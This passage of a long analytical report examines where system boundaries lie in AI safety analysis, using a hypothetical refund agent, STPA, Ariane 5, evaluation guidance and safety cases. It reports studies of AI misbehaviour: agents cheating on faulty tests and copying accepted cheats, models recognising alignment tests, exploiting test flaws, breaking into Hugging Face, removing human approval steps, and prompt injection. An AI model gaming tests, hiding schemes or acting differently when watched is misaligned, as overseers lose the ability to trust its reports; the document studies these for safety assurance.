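STPA begins with losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. For the refund agent, these could be lost money and exposed customer data. The analysts then identify the hazards that could lead to those losses, draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and look for commands that could cause a hazard. Last, they ask how each unsafe command might come about.

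Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the system boundary around "the parts of the system over which the system designers have some control" before listing hazards. In their example of a nuclear power plant, whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on where the nearest city is. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, and perhaps not the city's location. The analysts therefore treat the release as the hazard and assume the worst about the wind.

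The same reasoning applies if we replace the wind with a supplier outside the boundary. The refund agent's maker can control whether the harness pays out based on a single record, even though it cannot control whether the order server returns the wrong one. An STPA analyst would therefore look for designs in which a wrong record does not lead to a wrong payment. In a carve-out, by contrast, the conclusion depends on whatever lies outside the boundary working correctly.

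The handbook's rules for hazards also prevent a company from narrowing its objective to what its own parts do, which a carve-out would let it do. Leveson and Thomas require hazards to describe the state of the whole system without naming individual components. "The agent pays someone who is not owed a refund" is a hazard, and "the translation model fails" is a possible cause of it. The analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint, which here is that the agent must pay only customers who are owed refunds. The maker cannot show that the agent meets this constraint with evidence about the harness alone.

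Each command in the diagram can be unsafe in four ways. In the refund agent, the harness might not send the command to pay, so a customer gets nothing. It might send the command when it should not, or at the wrong time, such as before the screening model has returned its result. A command can also last too long or stop too soon, though this hardly applies to a single payment. The analysts then look for causes, including gaps in feedback. For example, the harness receives confirmation from the API that the payment went through, but not that the recipient was owed the money.

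STPA requires little more from suppliers than a description of how their parts interact with the rest of the system. Most of the work falls to the integrator, who has to model people and procedures as well as software. The analysis can be as wide in scope as an inclusive report, but it produces requirements and ideas for tests rather than evidence that a supplier's controls worked last year.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The harm was a leak of the company's code. Mylius drew the boundary around the whole company, including its staff, and left the internet outside. The paper examined one of 18 hazards in detail, through four unsafe commands.

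The analysis identified technical, human and organisational causes. A bug could leave a reset of the agent's memory incomplete, with no check to reveal it. Staff who noticed a leak might delay shutting the agent down because of pressure to finish the research, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. Testing the model alone would not reveal either of the last two problems. Mylius points out that the method does not assume a particular kind of failure, so it can find problems in processes that work as designed.

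These results show that STPA can produce plausible causes for an AI agent, but not that it finds more than another careful method would. The analysis started from a published sketch of a safety case that was not meant to be exhaustive, and nobody analysed the same system with another method. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers. The scenario was also easier than the refund agent in one respect, because nearly everything in it belonged to one company.

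Mylius cites a pilot at Google that gives better evidence of the method's practical value. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found everything the older methods found, and more. However, they are promoting their own method, and their handbook does not set out the individual comparisons.

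### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight. The cause was its inertial reference system, a component that measures a rocket's orientation and movement and had worked well on the older Ariane 4. According to the Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket lost all information about its direction and position when both of its inertial reference systems shut down. One was a backup for the other, but they had identical hardware and software.

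The fault lay in a function that aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers let this function run for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. They had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

The function calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a format that cannot hold values above 32,767. On an Ariane 4 flight the number stayed well below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the number became too large. The backup unit treated this as a failure and shut down, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight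 data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail, and had protected four of the seven variables they identified as at risk. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the unit's computer. They reasoned that these values either had physical limits or a large margin of safety. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against flight data. Partners at several contractual levels had agreed to the decision, but the volume of documents obscured it from outside reviewers.

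The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 would need, but did not test it on that flight path. A ground test with simulated signals could have done so, and the board concluded that it would have exposed the fault.

The tests of the complete flight control system offered another chance. The original plan was to include the real units and feed them artificial signals. In 1992 the project decided to use a substitute instead, meaning a simulated component in place of the real one. The engineers had several reasons:

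- They considered the units fully qualified by the earlier tests.
- The test electronics could not produce signals precise enough to check navigation.
- They could simulate failures only with a model of the unit.
- The unit worked in steps of one millisecond and the simulator in steps of six, which made it hard to connect them.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it was wrong to leave the real unit out of the system test. Such a test has to check that the parts work together for the particular mission, so including the unit would have been better, even with less precise signals. The board allows simulators where a real part is impractical, but only if engineers carefully check that earlier tests have covered everything the simulator leaves out. Here the earlier tests had not covered the flight path, so it remained untested when the unit was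 left out of the later ones. The same flaw appears in the audit chain where three companies each left the matching of records to the next.

In the terms of modular safety cases, the unit's guarantee depended on an assumption of use about horizontal velocity, and nobody had recorded it where Ariane 5's engineers would check it. To address this, the board recommended that every mission-critical device come with a declaration of its limitations, and that the project identify the implicit assumptions in its flight software and check them against the restrictions on the equipment. A safety element out of context would have needed the same check, which would have helped only if the supplier had recognised that it was making an assumption.

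The other two treatments might have caught the problem without that insight. The SOUP classification assumes that software will fail, so anyone applying it to the unit would have noticed that the backup ran the same software and offered no protection. An STPA analyst might have asked what happens when the main computer acts on wrong data, whatever the cause. Both points are easier to see in hindsight, and a hurried analyst could have missed them.

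### Which treatments depend on knowing how a component fails?

Ariane's engineers expected the unit to fail through random hardware faults, such as a broken circuit. For those faults, it makes sense to shut the unit down and switch to a spare. But this failure came from a design error, which affects both units under the same conditions, so the safeguard shut down two units whose hardware was working.

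The safety element out of context depends most heavily on such a theory. A chip supplier can often give its customers a table of how the chip may fail and how often, because identical circuits wear out in similar ways. Leveson and Thomas object that calculating failure rates this way requires failures to follow a statistical pattern, which software failures do not. Testers can collect statistics on a language model's failures, because it can give different answers to the same request, but those statistics depend on which requests they send. A model that mishandles one in 1,000 ordinary refund emails could mishandle most emails from a fraudster who has found wording that works.

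A modular safety case requires knowing the conditions under which a guarantee holds. The payment company can list these conditions because people designed its API around explicit rules. Nobody can yet write a complete list of the emails that will lead the refund agent's main model to propose the wrong account. The model's supplier could guarantee a low error rate on emails like those in its tests, but the agent's maker would then have to show that customers will send only similar emails, and customers can write anything.

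The SOUP classification and STPA need less of this knowledge, which makes them easier to apply to a language model. With either, the maker can start from "the main model proposes a refund to the wrong person" without knowing why that would happen. The maker still has to know what the bad output would lead to, and analysts who reach STPA's final step still have to suggest causes. They can miss some, but a safeguard that blocks the wrong payment may work even if nobody thought of the cause.

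If the maker assumes that all five suppliers' parts fail at once, however, the only safe refund agent is one that never pays. A working agent has to rely on some of those parts, and it makes sense to rely on the ones whose limits somebody can state. For instance, the maker could accept the payment company's guarantee and assume that the main model will fail. The harness could then compare the sender's email address with the one on the order record before it pays. That check would stop the $140 from going to a stranger with the same surname, and the maker can test it without knowing how the model works.

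## What do current AI evaluations and safety cases count as the system?

The refund agent's maker can prevent some wrong payments by comparing the sender's email address with the one on the order record. The harness makes that comparison, so an evaluator who tests only the main model cannot tell whether the check works. An evaluator who reports on "the refund agent" may have tested any of four things.

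| What the evaluator tests | What the test includes | What it could show about the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model | Text in and text out | How often the main model copies the wrong account number from a prepared order record |
| The model in a standard harness | The model, plus tools and rules that evaluators use for many models | How well the main model carries out long tasks compared with its rivals |
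| The product as sold | The maker's harness, prompts and rules with all three models, often with substitutes for outside services | Whether the address check stops a wrong refund that the main model has proposed |
| The product in its real setting | The same product with live order records, real payments, customers and the shop's staff | Whether money reaches the customers who are owed it |

Each row of the table involves more organisations than the one above it. Testing the bare model involves one supplier, while testing in the real setting involves the maker, the shop and all five suppliers.

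Readers can easily mistake a result about a product for a result about a model. For example, OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model and an updated harness for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, together finish computer-use tasks 1.9 times as fast. A company that puts the model into its own harness cannot tell from that figure how much of the gain to expect.

### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

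OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) advises independent organisations that test the most capable models. Evaluators used to treat a model as a chatbot, sending it a question and judging the answer. Models now use tools over many steps, and OpenAI argues that the harness can therefore determine whether an ability shows up in a test at all. A model may finish a long task in a harness that saves its progress and retries failed actions, but never finish it in a simpler one.

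OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to state what kind of claim they are testing and to choose a harness that suits it. It distinguishes three kinds:

- **What a system can do.** Evaluators should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. The refund agent's maker might test whether the main model, given good tools, could get round the $200 rule by splitting a $300 refund in two.
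- **How systems compare.** Evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and use either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses that they chose in advance. The maker might test which of two models copies account numbers more accurately.
- **How well safeguards hold.** Evaluators should mount the strongest attack that the expected attacker could credibly manage within a stated budget. The maker might test whether the screening model still catches false claims from a fraudster who has had a week to try different wordings.

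The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found evidence that the setup affects results. It ran models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. According to OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the best score was a lower bound on what the models could do.

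The 59% gain is the largest rather than a typical one, and it came from a bigger budget, not a better harness. Extra attempts help most where success is easy to check, as it often is in hacking. A refund agent that gets one chance at each payment might gain much less. OpenAI also gives examples of the harness itself affecting results. Its GPT-5.5 model did better on OpenAI's own cyber ranges when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session to keep the relevant details available. On CORE-Bench, another test for agents, switching to Anthropic's Claude Code harness changed both the score and the cost.

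OpenAI suggests that future standards require evaluators to report the following, unless security or confidentiality prevents it:

- the claim that the evaluation supports;
- what the tasks are and which skills or failures they test;
- the tested system, meaning the model, its reasoning setting, its access to tools, the harness and the safeguards;
- the budget, including tokens, attempts, time and cost;
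- how the evaluators drew out the result, and how closely the test matches the broader claim;
- how they checked for distortions, such as answers that the model had seen in training.

The last item can greatly change a result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 hours after reviewers threw out the successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tests.

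A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo Research, another evaluator, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform on purpose, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of those runs, and in none of the comparison runs, its written reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the same model will behave in its real setting.

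OpenAI's list would work well for the main model and the harness, but less well for the refund agent's other dependencies. "Access to tools" covers which tools the model could use, but not who runs them or whether they were real services. An evaluator could complete every item without mentioning that the order server was a substitute. This gap is understandable in guidance about frontier models, but a maker who used the list would need to add who supplies each tool and whether the test used the real tool.

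OpenAI also asks people testing its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, because users are likely to rely on it. That makes sense for programmers, but the shop's customers will never use Codex. OpenAI stands to gain if Codex becomes the standard harness, although the command-line version is open source.

### Singapore's advice on testing systems

Six weeks later, Singapore AISI published advice that starts from the product. The agency warns that a model that scores well on a public leaderboard may still fail once a company combines it with its own data, filters and workflows. It recommends that evaluators use the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, including earlier conversations that could affect what the system does next. For the refund agent, this would mean sending whole emails through the harness, including emails from customers who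 have written before.

Singapore AISI recommends measuring both the outcome and the steps that led to it, and checking whether an agent did what it reports having done. It also suggests that evaluators name some failures as unacceptable whatever the overall score. If one of these occurs in testing, the developer has to fix it and test again. The refund agent's maker could include paying an account that isn't on the order record among these failures.

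When a whole system does badly, Singapore AISI advises testing its components to find out why. If the refund agent leaks a customer's address, for example, component tests could show whether the leak happens when the harness calls a tool or when the agent writes its reply, and so which safeguard needs work. But if the whole system passes, an evaluator who follows this order may never test the components separately, and could miss a weakness in one of them that the test emails didn't expose.

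The advice is a list of good practices, not a report of results. An evaluator can follow it for the harness and the models with ordinary access. For the order server, the evaluator must either get permission to test the real service or build a substitute and check its accuracy.

### What system cards cover

Suppliers publish many of their own results in system cards, which usually concern a model. The AI Agent Index found agent-specific cards for only four of 30 agents. OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, also treats the model as the unit. It applies risk assessment to models the company has released and, for some risks, to models it uses internally.

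A model's card can still contain evidence about tools. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes results on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model treats as an instruction. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks sent directly through chat rarely succeeded, but attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The results for tools and outside content matter more to the refund agent's maker, because the main model reads translated emails and order records. But those results come from OpenAI's test setup, and the maker's order server may let in text that OpenAI never tried.

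In September 2026, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. If a company that builds a product on the model takes a clean result as proof that the model will behave in that product, it is drawing a conclusion that OpenAI expressly declined to draw.

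### Macrosystems and scope in safety cases

According to the traditional definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes, a safety case shows that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Specifying both should make the system boundary easier to draw than in an evaluation, but a model sold through an API has no single application.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) propose that developers begin by defining the "macrosystem", the whole collection of AI models, other software and people that the AI needs to work and to be safe. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, plus the contractors who review flagged outputs and the procedures for restricting the model's use. They separate the macrosystem from the deployment setting, which is whatever the macrosystem interacts with, including users and online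 services.

The method has six steps. Developers define the macrosystem and where they want to deploy it, then list the outcomes they consider unacceptable. They justify their assumptions about the deployment setting, for example that companies with special access will obey the terms of service. They then divide the macrosystem into subsystems, such as one copy of a model and the program that monitors it. Finally, they estimate the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself, and then the risk that several cause one by interacting.

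The risks from separate subsystems are hard to combine. If each of *n* subsystems independently had probability *p* of causing an unacceptable outcome, the probability that at least one did so would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1,000 subsystems with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, that is about 9.5%. Clymer and colleagues reject this formula, partly because developers who notice a failed attempt to cause such an outcome would strengthen their defences before the next one. The formula would not suit the refund agent either, because a single misleading email might fool both the main model and the screening model, so their failures might not be independent.

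The definition is ambiguous about whether the refund agent's order server belongs to the macrosystem or the deployment setting. The agent cannot work without the server, which suggests the macrosystem, but the server is also an online service, which would put it in the deployment setting. The paper is about AI developers who own most of what they deploy, so this ambiguity rarely arises in its examples.

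If the maker counts the server as part of the macrosystem, the safety case must include an analysis of how the server could fail, and if the maker counts it as part of the setting, the safety case must still justify the assumption that it returns the right records. Justifying the assumption takes less work, and a maker short of time might support it with only a sentence from the supplier's website.

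Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, cover the system boundary under scope, one of their four components of a safety case, alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope should describe in detail the system and how people will use it. It should also state which changes the case already allows for, which changes require a new case, and any time limit, assumptions and excluded uses. In their example, developers allow for a year of improvements in harnesses and prompts, after which they must prepare a new safety case.

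Buhl and colleagues use "developers" to mean organisations that train frontier AI systems. They explicitly exclude companies that build products on top of those systems, so the refund agent's maker would read such a safety case rather than write one. They expect the case's scope to help these readers avoid unsafe uses and manage risks the case does not cover. They also expect scopes to be very broad, because suppliers release general-purpose models for almost any use. They suggest that developers may have to write cases for specific applications instead.

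Later writers have moved further towards treating the whole product as the system. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and similar arguments. They argue that nobody can assess a model's safety apart from the prompts, tools and user workflows that shape its behaviour. They offer this argument as background and a reason for the review, not as a finding from the 112 studies. They recommend claims that state the context and the limits of the developer's control. Mylius makes a similar point about filters, monitors and identity checks, whose interactions may produce behaviour that separate analyses would miss.

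### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not capable of causing severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. They reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances. They tested Gemini on tasks that stood in for these abilities and concluded that it did not meet these requirements.

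*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026) reviews the argument. The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of full-time work for the team. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance and AI evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case.

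Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The team then used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, to look for reasons each claim might be wrong. They also independently worked out how severe harm could occur and wrote three arguments against DeepMind's conclusion.

The reviewers found a problem with the main claim, which concerns "AI model X in deployment Y". DeepMind had described the models it tested and the test environments, but not the system its staff would use. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the model alone or also its harness, memory, tools and guardrails. They did not know how many copies would run, how freely each could act, or what would happen when DeepMind updated the model. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within Google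 DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers drew up their own model of a realistic deployment, with eleven components, including the person who sets the task, the harness, the stored memory, the gateway to tools, the monitors and the people who respond to incidents. They write in one place that DeepMind's evaluations tested only one of these components, the language model itself, but elsewhere that the evaluations "mainly" tested the model in isolation. The weaker wording is safer, because some tasks required the model to change a configuration file or read logs, which it could not do without some kind of harness.

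The missing boundary matters because other components could supply the abilities that DeepMind found lacking. A model may know little about its surroundings until a harness gives it internal documents and notes from earlier sessions. A harness that carries out many harmless-looking steps in sequence could also hide a harmful plan that the model could not have hidden alone. The reviewers identified these plausible routes through discussion and reading, and did not demonstrate them on a running system. The routes still show that results for the model do not automatically apply to the agent.

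The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They recommended that developers state whether a safety case covers the base model, the model in its harness, or the full arrangement with tools, memory, monitors and people.

DeepMind's researchers clarified the intended main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply from them. The reviewers praise the safety case for its clear argument and open-source evaluations, and they attribute its gaps to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind alone. They applied the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case for one. Some of their criticisms would matter less for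 an exploratory research paper, but even such a paper needs to define "AI model" before others can reuse its conclusion.

### When the model comes from another company

Two of the reviewers and four new colleagues then tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case for a customer in an August 2026 trial. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft safety case for RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a Gemini 2.5 coding agent to write some of its software.

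DeepMind's case did not transfer well. It covered use inside Google and assumed that Google's staff would oversee the model, but a customer that buys the model does not get that oversight. The thresholds for harm also differed, since the reviewers had taken DeepMind's "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The objections from the earlier review remained unanswered.

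RobotCorp's own safety case defines the system boundary explicitly. The system includes Gemini as RobotCorp has configured it, the harness and its permissions, the checks on the code it writes, and changes to the robots that limit the damage from bad code. It excludes the Gemini agent as Google supplies it, the internet, the law and the person who makes the decision. Barrett and colleagues write that RobotCorp assures "the configured instance, and not the model".

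The system boundary therefore runs through Gemini. RobotCorp needs evidence about how Gemini behaves in RobotCorp's harness, but relies on Google for how Gemini was made. The refund agent's maker could divide its main model in the same way. The RobotCorp case also follows Buhl and colleagues' advice to specify which changes matter. Its claim lasts three months, and switching to a new version of Gemini requires fresh checks before the agent can add code to the product again.

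The trial shows that a customer can write down a usable boundary around a model it did not build. RobotCorp is fictional and the team had little evidence to put into the case, so the trial does not show that the resulting argument would succeed. The team set out to decide whether to deploy the agent, but by the end it had changed the decision to whether to invest in more controls and evidence.

### The case for testing models alone

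Results for a bare model, or for a model in a standard harness, are easier to repeat than results from a live test, because an evaluator can keep the prompts, tools and scoring the same. In a live test of the refund agent, the order records and the suppliers' software may change between runs, so a different score might have nothing to do with the model.

They are also easier to compare. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for all the models in each batch of estimates. When it added tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Readers can be fairly confident that a difference in scores reflects a difference between models. Singapore AISI prefers to test whole systems, but concedes that the results depend heavily on context and are hard to compare across deployments.

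One careful study of a model could also help many product makers, because nearly all the products in the AI Agent Index rely on one of three model families. Many small makers probably have no one who knows how to attack a model, and it would be wasteful for every online shop's supplier to repeat the study.

The most reusable result would be that a model cannot do something harmful in any realistic harness, because every maker could rely on it without checking the effect of its own tools. Barrett and colleagues, who criticise DeepMind's case, agree that a true inability case would be very useful to customers. They doubt that such a case will remain possible for the most capable models, and point to OpenAI's agents, which broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026.

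Such a result would also require more than tests of the bare model. Clymer and colleagues point out that testers are unlikely to find the best possible harness for a given task. The testers would have to show that their harness comes close enough to the best one, or that somebody will reassess the model as harnesses improve. A strong claim about the model alone therefore depends on tests in several good harnesses, as OpenAI's guidance on capability claims also implies.

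Model-only testing is most useful for hazards that begin with the model's own output. The supplier of the refund agent's main model could measure how often the model miscopies account numbers, and all the supplier's customers could use the result. But if the order server returns the wrong person's record, even a model that copies perfectly will pass on the wrong account number.

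## Can a system be unsafe when every part has passed its own test?

The refund agent's main model can copy account numbers perfectly and still send $140 to a stranger if the order server gives it the wrong record. A good test of the order server would catch that. Other failures are harder to find because each part passes its own test and the harm comes from how the parts interact.

Software engineers have long studied features that work separately but conflict when combined, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) applies the idea to agents. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves, with a deliberately small counterexample, that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. In the refund agent, for instance, one tool might read customers' addresses and another might send emails. An agent with both tools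 can leak an address, even though neither tool can do so by itself. Researchers have also misused combinations of models that were each safe alone. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) adds that a monitor would have to read every agent's context, which is a practical obstacle when the agents belong to different parties with different safeguards.

A proof that such failures are possible doesn't show how common they are. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often they occur among skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to an agent. The researchers collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and listed what each could do, such as read files or send data over a network. Of these, 651 contained none of ten forbidden combinations of abilities. An automatic scan of all 211,575 pairs of those 651 skills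 found a forbidden combination in 22.25% of the pairs. After a human audit of 200 flagged combinations, the researchers estimated that about 18% were real risks and the rest were false alarms, which would make roughly 4% of all the pairs risky.

The installed skills determine what an agent can do, but even a risky pair does harm only if the model uses it. When Wang and colleagues made an openly harmful request, Claude Haiku 4.5 issued a harmful tool call in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In another experiment, they varied only the installed skills, and compliance was highest with none installed.

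### When one part's output becomes another's instruction

A language model receives its instructions and its data as text in the same context, so a tool's result can change which tool the model calls next and with what inputs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) attributes more of an agent's risk to this influence of results on later calls than to individual tool calls.

Suppose a customer writes to the refund agent in Portuguese and quotes an old email from the shop: "A manager has approved your refund." The translation model gets every word right but drops the quotation marks. The main model then reads the sentence as a new approval and proposes a refund that the shop has already paid. The translation model would pass a test of whether it preserves meaning, order numbers and amounts, and the main model would pass a test on English emails with the quotation marks in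 place. Only a test that runs the two models in sequence would show the problem.

An agent's own earlier work can affect it in a similar way. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated office where they could list, read and write files, and where every change persisted. The benchmark has 157 conversations of up to 20 turns. In most of them, a simulated employee begins with ordinary requests and later makes a risky one. In one conversation, the agent explains a software release policy and corrects a number in the policy file. The employee then mentions a deadline, and next asks for a change that would remove human approval. A run counts as a failure only if the file ends up in an unsafe state, whatever the agent wrote in its reply.

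Across nine models, 44.4% of 1,403 scored attempts ended with an unsafe file. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, at 92.9%. In one group of scenarios about weakening human control of AI, the average rate was 93.3%. Agents usually failed more often when the risky request came after ordinary work than when it came in the first turn.

This last result suggests that testing requests one at a time can make an agent look safer than it is. However, the conversations differed in more than the timing of the risky request, and each was run only once per model. The risky request also came from the user rather than from another part of the system. Bisconti and colleagues did not test agents that pass work to each other, though they expect problems there too, because one agent's output can serve as another's instruction or justification.

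### When each part relies on a check that another is thought to make

The supplier of the refund agent's screening model might test it on false claims and assume that the harness has already confirmed the sender's identity. The harness's programmers might have left out that step because they thought the screening model handled it. Both parts would pass their own tests, because the screening model catches the false claims and the harness sends no refund without a verdict, but neither would confirm the sender's identity.

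The three carve-out reports on record matching had the same gap. A modular safety case would reveal it, but only if the supplier had written down the screening model's assumption. Reviewers could then see that the harness's module had no matching claim.

AI models complicate the problem because they may infer from a single word in their context that somebody has checked something. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code failed it. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

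Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. The increase came from an extra sentence telling the agents that the system accepted any code that passed the tests they could see. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it.

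After a teammate's cheat appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In further experiments with the same cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that auditors had later withdrawn the acceptance. In their written reasoning, agents often gave the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy. The automatic test had shown only that the code produced an expected value, but the agents took its label to mean that the method was allowed.

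Permission cannot be the whole explanation, because agents could also learn how to cheat from the record. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat copied it. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped. Three rounds after the first results, the cheating rate was 12% in networks with warnings and 30% in those without.

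The rates Vaid reports should not be taken as typical of AI agents. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. But for gpt-5.6-luna on these problems, the 7% rate from tests of single agents was a very poor guide to how teams behaved.

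Similar conditions could arise in the refund agent if its harness marked every payment under $200 as "approved" and later gave the main model those records as precedents. The main model might then treat those payments as if a person had agreed to them, when "approved" meant only that no rule had stopped them.

### When two parts share a weakness

Suppose the refund agent's maker has 10,000 test requests (all numbers in this example are invented). The main model proposes a wrong refund for 200 of them, or 2%. To test the screening model separately, the maker shows it a wrong refund for each of the same requests, and it misses 500, or 5%.

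If the two models' errors are independent, the screening model misses 5% of the main model's 200 errors, which leaves 10 wrong payments, or 0.1% of requests. But the two suppliers may have built their products on the same base model, a general model that companies adapt for particular uses. Emails that cause errors in one product may then cause errors in the other. If the screening model misses half of the main model's errors, there are 100 wrong payments, or 1% of requests.

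| Out of 10,000 requests | Independent mistakes | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The main model proposes a wrong refund | 200 | 200 |
| The screening model misses a wrong refund when tested separately | 500 | 500 |
| Both models fail, and a wrong payment goes out | 10 | 100 |

Separate tests give the maker only the first two rows, which are the same in both cases. The third row depends on whether the two models fail on the same requests, which the maker can't work out from the two percentages. To find out, the maker has to run the models together, or collect the main model's actual errors and count how many the screening model misses. At an error rate of 2%, collecting 200 errors takes about 10,000 requests.

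Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the rate at which both fail on the same case is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is the extra amount due to correlation. The total cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, so with error rates of 2% and 5%, the refund agent's rate of wrong payments could be anywhere from zero to 2%. A correlation of about 0.3 produces the 1% in the example.

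A correlation of that size is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models, drawn from 15 models in five families, judge the same factual claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families. Errors in the models' written answers were about as strongly correlated overall.

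Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the errors they shared. With the same method, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. A second method gave a small difference in the opposite direction. These models made many mistakes, though, and would often have failed together by chance. In the refund example errors are rare, so correlation accounts for nine-tenths of the wrong payments. According to the formula, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce wrong payments from about 1.2% to 0.9% of requests. That reduction is worthwhile, but 0.9% is still about nine times the rate if errors were independent.

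Buying the two models from different companies doesn't guarantee even that much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors. On one set of questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced a direct link between the models. The refund agent's maker may not know which base model the screening supplier uses.

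The problem is clearest when a model checks its own answers. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models on questions about medical images. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. For every model, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were higher when it had written the answer itself, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjustment for lenient checkers and for mistakes that any checker would tend to accept.

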